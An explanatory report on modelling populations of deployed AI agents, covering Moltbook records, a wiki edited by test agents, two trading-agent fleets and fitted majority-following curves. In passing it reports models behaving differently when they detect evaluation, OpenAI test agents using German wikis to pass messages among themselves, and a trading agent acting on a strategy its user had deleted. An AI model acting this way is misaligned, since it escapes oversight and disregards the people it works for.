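# Modelling populations of deployed AI agents whose decision rules are opaque

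## What does it mean to model AI agents whose decision rules are opaque?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting a message, placing an order or casting a vote, with little human supervision. Large numbers of agents now operate alongside one another, for instance in trading fleets and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Modelling such a population means building a simpler system, usually a simulation or a set of equations, that predicts what the population will do. For example, an online marketplace might have four thousand agents that buy and sell for their owners. The company that runs the marketplace built none of the agents, which use language models from several providers. It expects eight thousand agents within a year and wants to know how prices and the number of failed deals will change.

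Doubling the number of agents should double every total if each agent ignores the others, but agents that can see one another's prices or posts generally don't. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured how strongly language-model agents follow a majority and found that the effect depends on group size. Beyond a critical size, which differs between models, the agents no longer reached agreement. Increasing the group size can also reverse a result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents that met in random pairs and tried to settle on one of two words. For one pair of words, a single agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 favoured the first, while groups of six or more favoured the second, so tests on groups of five would have given the wrong answer for groups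 of fifty.

A *deployed agent* is a language model together with its instructions, tools, memory and surrounding software, acting in a real setting for an operator (the person or firm on whose behalf it runs). Its *decision rule* is the mapping from what it perceives and remembers to what it does. This mapping usually involves chance, so the same input can lead to different actions. A *population* is a set of deployed agents that can affect one another, directly or through something they share, such as a price. An *aggregate outcome* is a total or average over the population, such as a price, a vote share or a daily count. A decision rule is *opaque* when the modeller cannot read or derive it, even if they can observe its inputs and outputs.

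The same language model given two different sets of instructions makes two agents with different decision rules. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agent products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families at the end of 2025. The agents in the marketplace may therefore follow thousands of different rules even if they run on only a handful of models.

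### Why nobody can read the rule

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers specify how a model learns, but the training process determines what it learns. The paper uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. Researchers have traced some mechanisms inside the weights, but nobody can translate a whole model into a rule such as "buy when the price falls by five per cent". Even a complete record of a model's behaviour would not close this gap, because two models can give identical answers to every test through very different computations. If one of them relies on a brittle shortcut, the two may behave differently in a situation that the tests left out.

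Even readable weights would leave the agent's instructions and memory unknown. Outsiders cannot inspect the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, in a product that someone else runs. That text has large effects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X were given a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. On business platforms, the decision rule has no single owner. The platform supplies the software and the customer supplies the instructions, and Staufer and colleagues note that neither can fully see what the other contributed. Two copies of one agent can also come to behave differently once their memories hold different histories.

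The marketplace may also not know which accounts are agents or who operates them. Of the 30 products in the index, 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are AI. Seven published stable identifiers that a website can check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. So the "four thousand" in the example is an estimate, as is the number of operators behind those agents.

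Finally, a correctly measured decision rule can go out of date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. One of them, DeepSeek, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed those releases publicly, but none of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its published evaluations. To look for undisclosed changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to the next fragment of text. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something in the model or its hosting has changed. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public and which users might expect to stay fixed.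 No provider confirmed a particular case, although one replied that it makes changes regularly. Four months of records under one model name may therefore describe two decision rules.

### Agent-based models and the source of their rules

The usual tool for getting from individuals to a population is the *agent-based model*, a simulation that gives each agent a rule and computes the population's behaviour from the agents' interactions. The program assigns every agent a state, such as its stock of goods and its list of contacts. It then picks an agent, feeds the relevant part of the surroundings into that agent's rule, draws an action, and updates what the other agents will see next. It repeats this many times and adds up the results. Because each action is drawn at random, the modeller runs the simulation many times and reports a range of outcomes. For the marketplace, the modeller would run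 it with four thousand agents, compare the output with the records, and then run it with eight thousand.

The behaviour of a simulated population depends on the decision rule its agents follow. Modellers of human societies took their rules from behavioural theory where they could. Economics supplied agents that pick the best option open to them, and sociology supplied thresholds, where a person joins a protest, for example, once a certain share of others has joined. Modellers had little choice but to borrow these rules because, as Baumann and Starnini (2026) observe in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, researchers can rarely measure a person's response to social surroundings directly and must infer it from observational data, except in small controlled experiments. According to Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative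 social simulation*, modellers often just assumed rules that seemed sensible to them, with no clear link to data or existing theory.

There is no accepted theory of how AI agents make decisions. An economist can assume that a human trader prefers more money to less, but a modeller has no grounds for assuming this about an agent with unknown instructions. The agent's behaviour may also depend on details that a theory of choice would ignore. In Baumann and Starnini's experiments, agents running the small open model Mistral 7B decided whether to share a post. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23% of the time for each of three other political posts. A theory may still emerge. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, describe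 the lack of a general framework for group behaviour and propose one that summarises an agent with two numbers: how strongly it follows the majority and which way it leans by itself. Their framework gives the form of the decision rule, but researchers still have to measure the two numbers for each model and each pair of opinions.

Modellers can measure how an opaque agent behaves by querying it repeatedly. An agent without memory starts fresh each time, whereas a person asked the same question 200 times would get bored and remember earlier answers. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number of those contacts sharing a post, so each estimated probability has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. This took about two million queries per post. The result is a *response function*, which gives the measured probability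 that an agent takes an action, given what it is shown about the others. A *surrogate* is a simple fitted rule that stands in for the language-model agent in a simulation. It takes very little computation to run, so a simulation can contain far more agents than it would be practical to query.

### Three levels of access

How much of this is possible depends on what the modeller can see.

**Querying an agent** gives the most information, because the modeller can choose the situation, including one that has not yet occurred, and change one feature at a time. De Marzo and colleagues did this with nine language models and a hundred pairs of opposing opinions, telling an agent what all the others supported and asking for its own choice. But a useful query has to reproduce what the deployed agent would face, with its instructions, memory and tools in place, and usually only the agent's operator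 can do that. Contracts can also limit querying. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers they studied had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Answers to test prompts also may not match what the agent does in deployment, because some models recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently, as Barez and colleagues discuss.

**Logs of individual actions** show who did what, when, and ideally what information each agent had at the time. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model borrowed from the physics of magnets to records of agents revising their opinions over several rounds of discussion. The model predicted agents' collective behaviour on questions left out of the fitting. Those records came from experiments in which the researchers set the questions and decided which agents could hear which others. Marketplace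 logs are collected without that control. If agents rush to buy only on days when the price is low, the logs cannot show whether they are reacting to the price or to other agents' buying. Statisticians say that the two effects are not *identifiable*, meaning that the available data cannot determine which explanation is correct.

**Aggregate outcomes** are sometimes the only data available. Larooij and Törnberg stress that different individual mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern. Suppose that about 600 of 1,000 agents buy something each day. Each agent might buy with a probability of 60%, independently of the rest, or 600 agents might always buy and 400 never do. The average is the same, but a discount meant to win over hesitant buyers would reach 1,000 such buyers in the first population and none in the second. Daily totals help distinguish the two populations, since the total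 varies by about 15 from day to day in the first and stays fixed in the second, but this evidence is lost if the records give only a monthly average.

### Fitting well and predicting badly

*Calibration* means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observations. *Validation* means testing whether the calibrated model is right about things that weren't used to fit it. A small example, using numbers from Baumann and Starnini, shows how badly a well-calibrated model can fail validation.

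Suppose a modeller studies only agents that follow exactly ten accounts, and assumes that an agent's probability of sharing a post depends only on the fraction of those accounts that have shared it. The calibrated model reproduces the observed sharing frequency for every possible fraction. When two of the ten have shared, for example, the probability is at most 1%. Then the platform grows, and some agents come to follow a hundred accounts. When twenty of the hundred have shared, the fraction is the same, so the model still predicts at most 1%, but the measured probability is between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. The modeller could not have detected this error from the calibration data, because when every agent follows exactly ten accounts, the effect of the fraction can't be distinguished from the effect of the number of sharers. Doubling the size of the marketplace could well bring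 a change of this kind.

It also matters what the validation is about. A model may predict each agent's next move well when it starts from real records and still misjudge the group, because in a full simulation it has to work from its own earlier predictions, mistakes included. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested this on the public records behind *Physics of Agents*. Information about the neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of individual agents in all 16 settings, while the benefit for group forecasts depended on the conditions of the test. (Itkin follows the usage of machine learning, in which "validation data" serve to choose a model's settings and separate "test data" measure its performance. It is the test data that do the job of validation in the sense used here.)

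### Agents as the target, not as substitutes for people

Many simulations built on language models are instead meant to teach something about human society, with the model playing a person. Larooij and Törnberg review 35 papers of this kind, mainly to examine how the simulations were validated. Such a simulation has to match humans, and it may fail to for several known reasons. Language models tend to be too polite and too wordy, and they often stereotype social groups. They are also trained on scientific literature, so an apparent discovery may only repeat a published finding.

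When AI agents are themselves the subject, these are no longer errors. If an agent haggles more politely than a person would, a good model of the marketplace includes that politeness. If agents copy one another because their training data described herd behaviour, their copying still affects the price. Modellers compare the model's output with the recorded behaviour of agents, and Itkin states explicitly that reproducing this behaviour does not establish anything about human societies.

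Still, the experiments so far mostly use agents much simpler than deployed ones. The agents in Baumann and Starnini's experiments have a one-sentence role and no memory, and all they learn about their contacts is a count. Deployed agents may have a detailed persona and a long history, and they can read what their contacts wrote and see who wrote it. A bare model answering prompts in a laboratory is therefore also a substitute, in this case for a deployed agent, and only records of agents at work can show how good a substitute it is.

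## What do records of agents already in use show?

Public records of deployed agents include posts and comments on Moltbook, edits that agents made to a small wiki, trades by two fleets of trading agents, and transactions on public blockchains. The records differ mainly in how much they preserve of the information each agent had when it acted.

### The Moltbook record

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer and wakes it on a schedule. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyses the platform's activity up to 6 October 2026, covering about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents. A modeller can see each post's text, author, time,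 votes and comments, but not the agent's private instructions, its language model or the posts it read before writing.

The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. The 33,578 posts identified as flooded by spam bots were less than 1% of the total but held about half of all stored comments. These posts were excluded from the analysis, which makes sense for studying ordinary agents. But ordinary agents could read the spam, so it was part of what they were reacting to.

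Activity on Moltbook is *heavy-tailed*: most posts attract little discussion, while a few attract an enormous amount. A common heavy-tailed pattern is the power law, in which the number of posts with *k* comments is proportional to *k*^−α. De Marzo and colleagues estimated α at 2.22 for posts with at least 100 comments, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 in earlier research on Reddit. A power law fitted the launch period well, but a lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme values, was a better fit for the full eight months.

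Interest in a post fades quickly. The percentage growth in a post's comments, measured over each half hour, fell roughly as 1/*t*^1.23, where *t* is the post's age, so a tenfold increase in age cuts the growth rate by a factor of about 17. Earlier research on Twitter found a similar decay, close to 1/*t*.

The agents differ most clearly from people in how they vote. On Reddit, average upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments. On Moltbook, they grow as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes on average. A general reluctance to vote would not explain this, because it would lower upvotes by the same factor for discussions of every size and leave the exponent at 1.

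Tests rejected four explanations that could depend on discussion size. Downvotes are too rare to matter, at 0.3% of votes. An author's reputation predicts upvotes, but accounting for it barely changes the effect of discussion size. Voting does not stop much earlier than commenting, since after one day a post has 99.4% of its three-day upvotes and 98.3% of its three-day comments. Disagreement among the commenters does not reduce upvotes. The cause of the pattern is still unknown, and a simulation that gave every reader fixed chances of commenting and voting would not reproduce it.

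### Why a power law does not reveal the decision rule

Many decision rules produce a heavy tail, including a preference for posts that are already popular. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) studied the platform's first three and a half days and found heavy-tailed activity, with short chains of replies connecting almost all the agents. Holtz warns that neither pattern is evidence of social interaction, because both also arise in non-social systems. Over the same days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, which looks much less like conversation.

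A simple model shows how little we can learn from the exponent. In this model, every visible post gains comments at a constant percentage rate *g*, and posts drop out of sight at random at a constant rate *d*. The probability that a post stays visible for longer than *t* is e^(−*dt*), and a post visible for a time *T* ends with about e^(*gT*) comments. The share of posts with more than *n* comments is therefore *n*^(−*d*/*g*), which is a power law with α = 1 + *d*/*g*.

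To match the Moltbook value of 2.22, the ratio of dropout to growth, *d*/*g*, must be 1.22. Growth of 10% an hour with dropout of 12.2% an hour gives this ratio, as does growth of 1% with dropout of 1.22%. The growth could come from agents that prefer busy discussions, a feed that ranks busy discussions higher, or commenters who return to answer replies. Other evidence can rule out some explanations. The model is wrong for Moltbook, even though it matches the tail, because it predicts that the average growth rate falls exponentially with a post's age, while the measured decay follows a power law.

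The shape of discussions poses a similar problem. On both Reddit and Moltbook, deeper discussions are narrower, and the mathematical relationship between depth and width is nearly the same. A process in which each comment attracts one reply on average would produce this relationship, and depth and width would both grow as the square root of the number of comments. But when De Marzo and colleagues measured depth and width separately on Moltbook, depth barely grew with the number of comments, while width grew almost in proportion to it.

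Telling such rules apart requires information about what each agent could see, and one record contains it. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit some small German wikis and used them to pass questions and answers to one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the edits of 1,201 usernames. The released data include the text of every page after each edit and the order of all edits. The wiki had no index, so a newcomer could find existing pages only through the list of recent edits or by guessing a name.

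The effect of a page's popularity (how many previous authors it had) could be separated from the effect of its visibility (how many of the last hundred lines in the list it filled). Among pages with similar popularity, a page that filled ten lines was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page that filled one. Among pages with similar visibility, having a few previous authors roughly doubled the chance of being chosen, but having more, up to fifty, made no further difference.

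In the paper's simulation, agents created a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from a list of the last hundred edits. At least 20 usernames edited 2.8% of the simulated pages, compared with 3.1% of pages in the data. The simulated agents had no preference for popular pages. Some pages still attracted many usernames because each edit put the page back at the top of the list, where other agents were more likely to find it. Even this record is incomplete, because it shows what was available to an agent but not what the agent read.

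### Who is acting?

A modeller of Moltbook cannot safely assume that each account is an agent following its own rule, because owners can tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw in the first days let outsiders post as any agent. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered at the time.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour. OpenClaw's heartbeat mechanism wakes agents at regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li therefore calculated the *coefficient of variation* of the intervals between posts (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Intervals of exactly four hours give a value of 0. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also have a mean of four hours, but their standard deviation is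 six hours, so the value is 1.5.

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Over the platform's first two weeks, 15.3% fell into the autonomous class, 54.8% into the human-influenced class and the rest in between. These percentages cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, or 17.6% of the total. Li also traced six themes that had drawn press attention, such as claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account.

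A serious weakness of the method is that an agent's timing can be irregular without any human involvement. An agent that wakes on schedule still decides each time whether to post. If it posts with probability *p* at each waking, independently of the past, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*), so it would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three-quarters of its wakings. An agent that posts on one waking in ten has a coefficient of 0.95, and if its chance of posting also varies with what it finds in the feed, the coefficient can exceed 1.

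The schedule is also uncertain. Li assumes that agents check Moltbook every four hours or more. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes a heartbeat that fires every 30 minutes by default. It also reports that a redesign of Moltbook's heartbeat instructions in March halved daily posts, so a change in timing can come from the platform.

The shutdown that Li used to check the method is another source of irregularity. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after a security breach and returned on 3 February. Li puts the gap at 44 hours, although the dates and times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An account with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score between 1.4 and 1.5 and so be classed as human-influenced. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

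Li also compared the timing classes with other signs of human influence, and found no significant association with promotional language and other suspicious content, or with the characteristics of the owners' X accounts. Li concludes that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human involvement. Some clusters of repetitive, promotional posts came entirely from irregular accounts. But a simple script could produce that pattern as easily as a person could, and scripts were certainly present. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments up to 5 February, and when two of them commented on the same post, the comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

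The main remaining support for the method is the shutdown. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li compares this with 36.9% overall, but the paper elsewhere reports an overall figure of 54.8%. Li takes the difference as confirmation that human-operated accounts returned first. But the platform had reset every agent's credentials, so no agent could return until its operator reconnected it. A quick return therefore shows that the operator was paying attention. Attentive operators may also prompt their agents more often, but the shutdown does not test whether they do.

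Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. The share of accounts with regular timing rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the three days after the restart. Li says this happened because agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before the human operators did, which is the opposite of the earlier claim.

Li acknowledges that the classes can't be tested, because there is no set of posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted. For now, the percentages are best read as measurements of how regularly accounts post. A modeller can't use them to remove human influence from the data. Counting accounts as separate agents may also be misleading, since the Wiz figures imply an average of 88 accounts per operator. If one person gives the same instruction to 88 accounts, the accounts' posts are closer to one independent observation than to 88.

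### Two fleets of trading agents

A platform can reduce this uncertainty by allowing only agents to act. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents run by their own laboratory, DX Research Group. In the first, 3,505 users put real cryptocurrency into individual accounts called vaults. For 21 days in February and March 2026, one agent per vault traded 12 speculative tokens. Users could write a strategy in plain language and set five sliders for preferences such as risk and trading frequency, but they could not place ordinary trades themselves.

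All the agents used the same Qwen model and the same prompt template. The system called the model 7.5 million times, and each call ended in a decision to buy, sell or do nothing. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on this fleet, explains that the laboratory's logs link every decision to the user's settings, the full prompt, the model's reasoning, the portfolio and the resulting trade. The settings, strategies and trades were also public.

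The same model behaved very differently under different instructions. Agents at the lowest setting of the activity slider traded on 2.8% of calls, and those at the highest on 16.8%. Of all trades, 92.9% took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. But on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour without exchanging any messages. Each purchase added to the trading volume that other agents saw next. The researchers could not determine how much of this buying came from the shared data, prompt or model.

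Small changes to the prompt had large effects in tests before the launch. When the researchers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. That figure measures only what the agents wrote, but another change altered their trading. When the researchers added numerical targets for how often agents at each activity level should do nothing, agents at the highest level traded on 8.3% of calls, compared with 10.7% for those at the middle level.

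The second fleet started in June 2026 and traded leveraged contracts on the exchange Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By mid-August, users had created between 500 and 599 agents, with about a hundred active at a time. Over four days in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of the exchange's retail traders. Over a week, 15% of active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of retail accounts. The simulation probably overstated the agents' results, because their orders always filled at the current price. But four days is a very short test. The paper's own rule is to count each market day as one observation, because all trades on the same day face the same price movements, so the comparison of completed trades has only four observations.

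Barton and colleagues attribute the agents' behaviour mainly to the software and settings around the model. Each step on the five-point risk slider raised leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it, by 0.425, whereas median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. The agents' prompt listed the three contracts that had gained most, and agents were 1.75 times as likely to choose a contract that just made this list as one that just missed it. Barton and colleagues also estimate that automatic orders to close a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the result by 0.39 percentage points per position, though not enough to make the fleet profitable.

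These are good reasons to include the surrounding software in a model, but they don't show that the language model is unimportant, because it hardly varied. The first fleet used only one language model, and 86 of the 91 agents active in the second fleet on 22 July used the same one. The researchers did compare three language models by replaying 416 recorded situations, and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

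The models also differed greatly in how predictable their decisions were, which matters when modelling a population of agents. In a version of the test without the option of doing nothing, the researchers presented each situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, while two Qwen models changed theirs in roughly 90 to 95%. Fleets built on these models could earn the same average return and still place very different patterns of orders.

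The authors have a stake in the platforms they describe, and outsiders can see only summaries of the second fleet's logs. But they report plainly that the second fleet lost money, and they list three findings they retracted.

### On-chain agents that may not trade by themselves

Anyone can inspect transactions on a public blockchain, which makes them a possible source of data on trading agents, but some of the "AI agents" in this market do not actually trade. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) selected ten projects that presented themselves as investment agents from more than 1,900 AI-branded cryptocurrency projects. Only three actively traded with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, such as earning interest on deposits, and five offered advice or simulated trades.

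Even a project's published wallet address wasn't enough to tell whether software had initiated a transaction or a person had signed it by hand. A decision rule fitted to such a wallet's transactions might therefore describe the owner's decisions rather than the agent's.

The survey sampled prominent projects of different kinds, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. It also ended in November 2025, before either of the DX fleets began. But interviews with the developers of two major agent frameworks also suggested that advanced autonomous trading was still rare. Two of the survey's three authors work for a cryptocurrency investment firm and the third for a blockchain company, although the findings are not favourable to the industry.

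### Variables that a model must include

| Record | Actions | Information available to the agent | Instructions | Who initiated the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posts, comments and vote totals | Not recorded for each agent | Platform files archived, owners' instructions hidden | Usually unknown |
| Wikis | Complete edits | Pages and recent edits, but not what the agent read | Not recorded | Almost entirely agents under test |
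| First trading fleet | Trades and decisions not to trade | Full prompts in the operator's logs | Public settings and strategies | Agents, within users' instructions |
| Second trading fleet | Mostly simulated trades | Operator's logs | Operator's logs | Agents, within users' instructions |
| Public wallets | Transactions | Not recorded | Usually hidden | Unknown |

Records from the wiki and the second trading fleet suggest that what agents are shown strongly influences what they choose. In the marketplace example from the previous section, the operator would need to log which offers each agent received, in what order, and which one it accepted. If the operator changes the ranking of offers when the number of agents doubles, a modeller who leaves out what the agents were shown will attribute the ranking's effect to the agents.

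In the second trading fleet, fixed differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. A simulation that gave every agent the average setting would miss the agents most likely to fail. Agents with a momentum strategy and the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of forced liquidations. The model also needs to specify what happens when instructions conflict. In the first fleet, the sliders limited what the strategy text could do, whereas in the second, the text often overrode the frequency slider.

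Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files with activity on the platform. Hard limits, such as caps on posting, changed behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they ran at each heartbeat (a scheduled check-in). The files applied across the platform, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and other events could have contributed to the changes in behaviour. Even so, a model of this period needs to include the platform's rules and the dates they changed, or it will combine behaviour from several different sets of rules.

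**Memory and current holdings.** An agent's past can affect its decisions long after the original information has disappeared. One agent in the second trading fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. It is unclear what agents on Moltbook remember. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia write that the agents draw on context from earlier interactions, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents have no persistent memory between sessions.

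Some social interactions may influence agents less than one would expect. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents learn from votes. They compared successive groups of each agent's posts to see whether later groups moved closer in meaning to the agent's most upvoted posts and away from its least upvoted ones. The movement was no greater than when they shuffled the votes. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more similar to that post.

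This is consistent with the copying on the wiki, because the wiki study measured responses to text available at the moment of writing, whereas Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting changes across many posts. The current feed is therefore a better candidate for inclusion in a model of Moltbook than an agent's history of votes.

A model should group accounts by operator where possible, and allow for human intervention and for agents leaving. Of 629 Moltbook accounts that Li classed as autonomous in an initial period, 75.4% posted nothing in the following days. Records of human intervention are particularly scarce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of information a reviewer would need to reconstruct a trading agent's decision, including its inputs, memory, model version and any human approval. None of the studies reviewed in the paper recorded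 all ten, and human intervention was among the three recorded least often.

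## How can one agent's responses be turned into a forecast for a group?

Records of agents at work rarely preserve what each agent knew when it acted. A modeller who can query an agent avoids this problem by writing the situation into the prompt. Suppose that every agent in the marketplace uses one of two standard contracts, A or B, and can see which one the others use. The modeller wants to know whether the agents will settle on one contract and, if so, which. The method has five steps:

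1. Describe a group to one agent, listing the other members and the contract each one uses, and ask the agent which contract it wants.
2. Repeat the query many times, because the answer varies, and record how often the agent chooses A.
3. Change the share of the group that uses A, from nobody to everybody, and repeat the queries for each share.
4. Fit a curve to the measured probabilities. This curve is the response function.
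5. Give the curve to every agent in a simulated population as its decision rule, and compute where the population ends up.

De Marzo and colleagues used a plain prompt that listed the other agents under random names with their opinions and asked the agent to choose an opinion. The prompt left out the agent's own current opinion, and the agent had no memory of earlier queries. They drew new names and shuffled the list for each query so that neither a name nor a position in the list could systematically affect the answer.

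The balance of opinion, *m*, describes the state of the group. It is the number of agents that support A minus the number that support B, divided by the group size, *N*. It equals 1 when everyone supports A, −1 when everyone supports B, and 0 when the group is evenly split. If 35 of 50 agents support A and the other 15 support B, *m* is 0.4.

### A curve with two parameters

The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted is

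*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1],

where *P*(*m*) is the probability that the agent chooses A. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, so *P*(*m*) rises from 0 to 1.

The parameter β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random whatever the others do, and at a very high β it almost always joins the larger side. *h* measures the agent's own leaning, with positive values favouring A. It has the same units as *m*, and the agent is equally likely to choose either option when *m* = −*h*. If *h* is 0.2, a 60 to 40 majority for B cancels out the agent's leaning towards A. If β is also 1.5, the agent chooses A 65% of the time when the group is evenly split, 86% of the time when *m* is 0.4, and 8% of the time when everyone else uses B.

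The curve is easy to fit because it is a logistic regression in another form. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A is 2β(*m* + *h*), which is a straight line in *m*. The slope of the line is 2β, and it crosses zero at *m* = −*h*.

De Marzo and colleagues measured how nine language models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, responded to 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control against gun rights, and a few were trivial, such as coffee against tea. The curve fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair well. When they plotted every response against β(*m* + *h*) instead of *m*, the points fell on a single S-shaped curve. This overlap is a weaker test than it looks, because each response has its own fitted β and *h*, and two free parameters can shift and stretch most S-shaped responses until they nearly coincide.

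Checking whether the fitted values hold when conditions change is more informative. Rewording the prompt's introduction in five ways preserved the S shape but changed β and *h*, in some cases enough that the forecast for the group could change. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0.1 and 0.5 made little difference for the two models tested. But *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) found that the leaning of the small model Phi-4 Mini almost disappeared as the temperature rose to about 0.3.

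De Nobili placed identical agents on a grid, showed each one whether its four neighbours had answered "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. A logistic regression on the logs then separated the agents' tendency to follow their neighbours from their preference for one answer regardless of the neighbours. In all three small open models tested, the preference was much stronger. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, the fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbours all said "no" would still answer "yes" about 94% of the time. Agreement in such a group comes mostly from this shared preference, and the agents would probably agree even without seeing one another's answers.

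The words "yes" and "no" are probably part of the reason. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* reports that most language models prefer one option name to another, and that the preference for "yes" is particularly strong. Its experiments therefore used the meaningless letters *k* and *z* and swapped them at random, which removed the leaning and left β as the only parameter. This is a good way to study majority-following in isolation, but a forecast for the marketplace would need the contracts' real names, because the deployed agents will respond to them.

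### From the curve to the population

To see where the population goes, suppose that one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its choice. Score each user of A as +1 and each user of B as −1, so that *m* is the average score. An agent that reconsiders chooses A with probability *P*(*m*) and B otherwise, which makes its new score 2*P*(*m*) − 1 on average. By the formula for *P*(*m*), this equals tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). The agent's old score was *m* on average, because the agent was a random member of the group. The balance of opinion therefore changes at the rate

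d*m*/d*t* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) − *m*,

where one unit of time is long enough for each agent to reconsider once on average. The balance stops moving when the two terms are equal:

*m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)).

A solution of this equation is a *fixed point*, a population state that stays the same when every agent responds to it. The calculation relies on the *mean-field approximation*, which treats each agent as reacting to the population average rather than to particular agents. The approximation suits these experiments because every agent sees all the others. It is riskier when agents see only their own contacts. Baumann and Starnini found that a response measured in one large group poorly predicted behaviour on networks.

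If agents have no leaning (*h* = 0), an even split is always a fixed point, but the population may not stay there. Suppose β is 0.8 and the group starts at *m* = 0.5, a split of 75 to 25. After every agent responds to this balance, the new balance is tanh(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38. Further rounds give 0.29, then 0.23, and the majority eventually disappears. If β is 1.5 and the group starts at only *m* = 0.1, a split of 55 to 45, the balance rises to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44, and eventually reaches about 0.86, a split of roughly 93 to 7. If B has the small initial lead, the group ends at −0.86 instead.

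When the imbalance *m* is small, tanh(β*m*) is almost equal to β*m*, so each round of responses multiplies the imbalance by about β. The imbalance grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1.

The fixed points change if each agent leans towards one option. With β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.2, the only fixed point is *m* ≈ 0.94, so agents that choose A 65% of the time in an evenly split group end up choosing it 97% of the time. With a weaker leaning of *h* = 0.1, there is also a stable fixed point at *m* ≈ −0.75, so a group that starts with enough agents using B can keep mostly using B even though every agent leans towards A.

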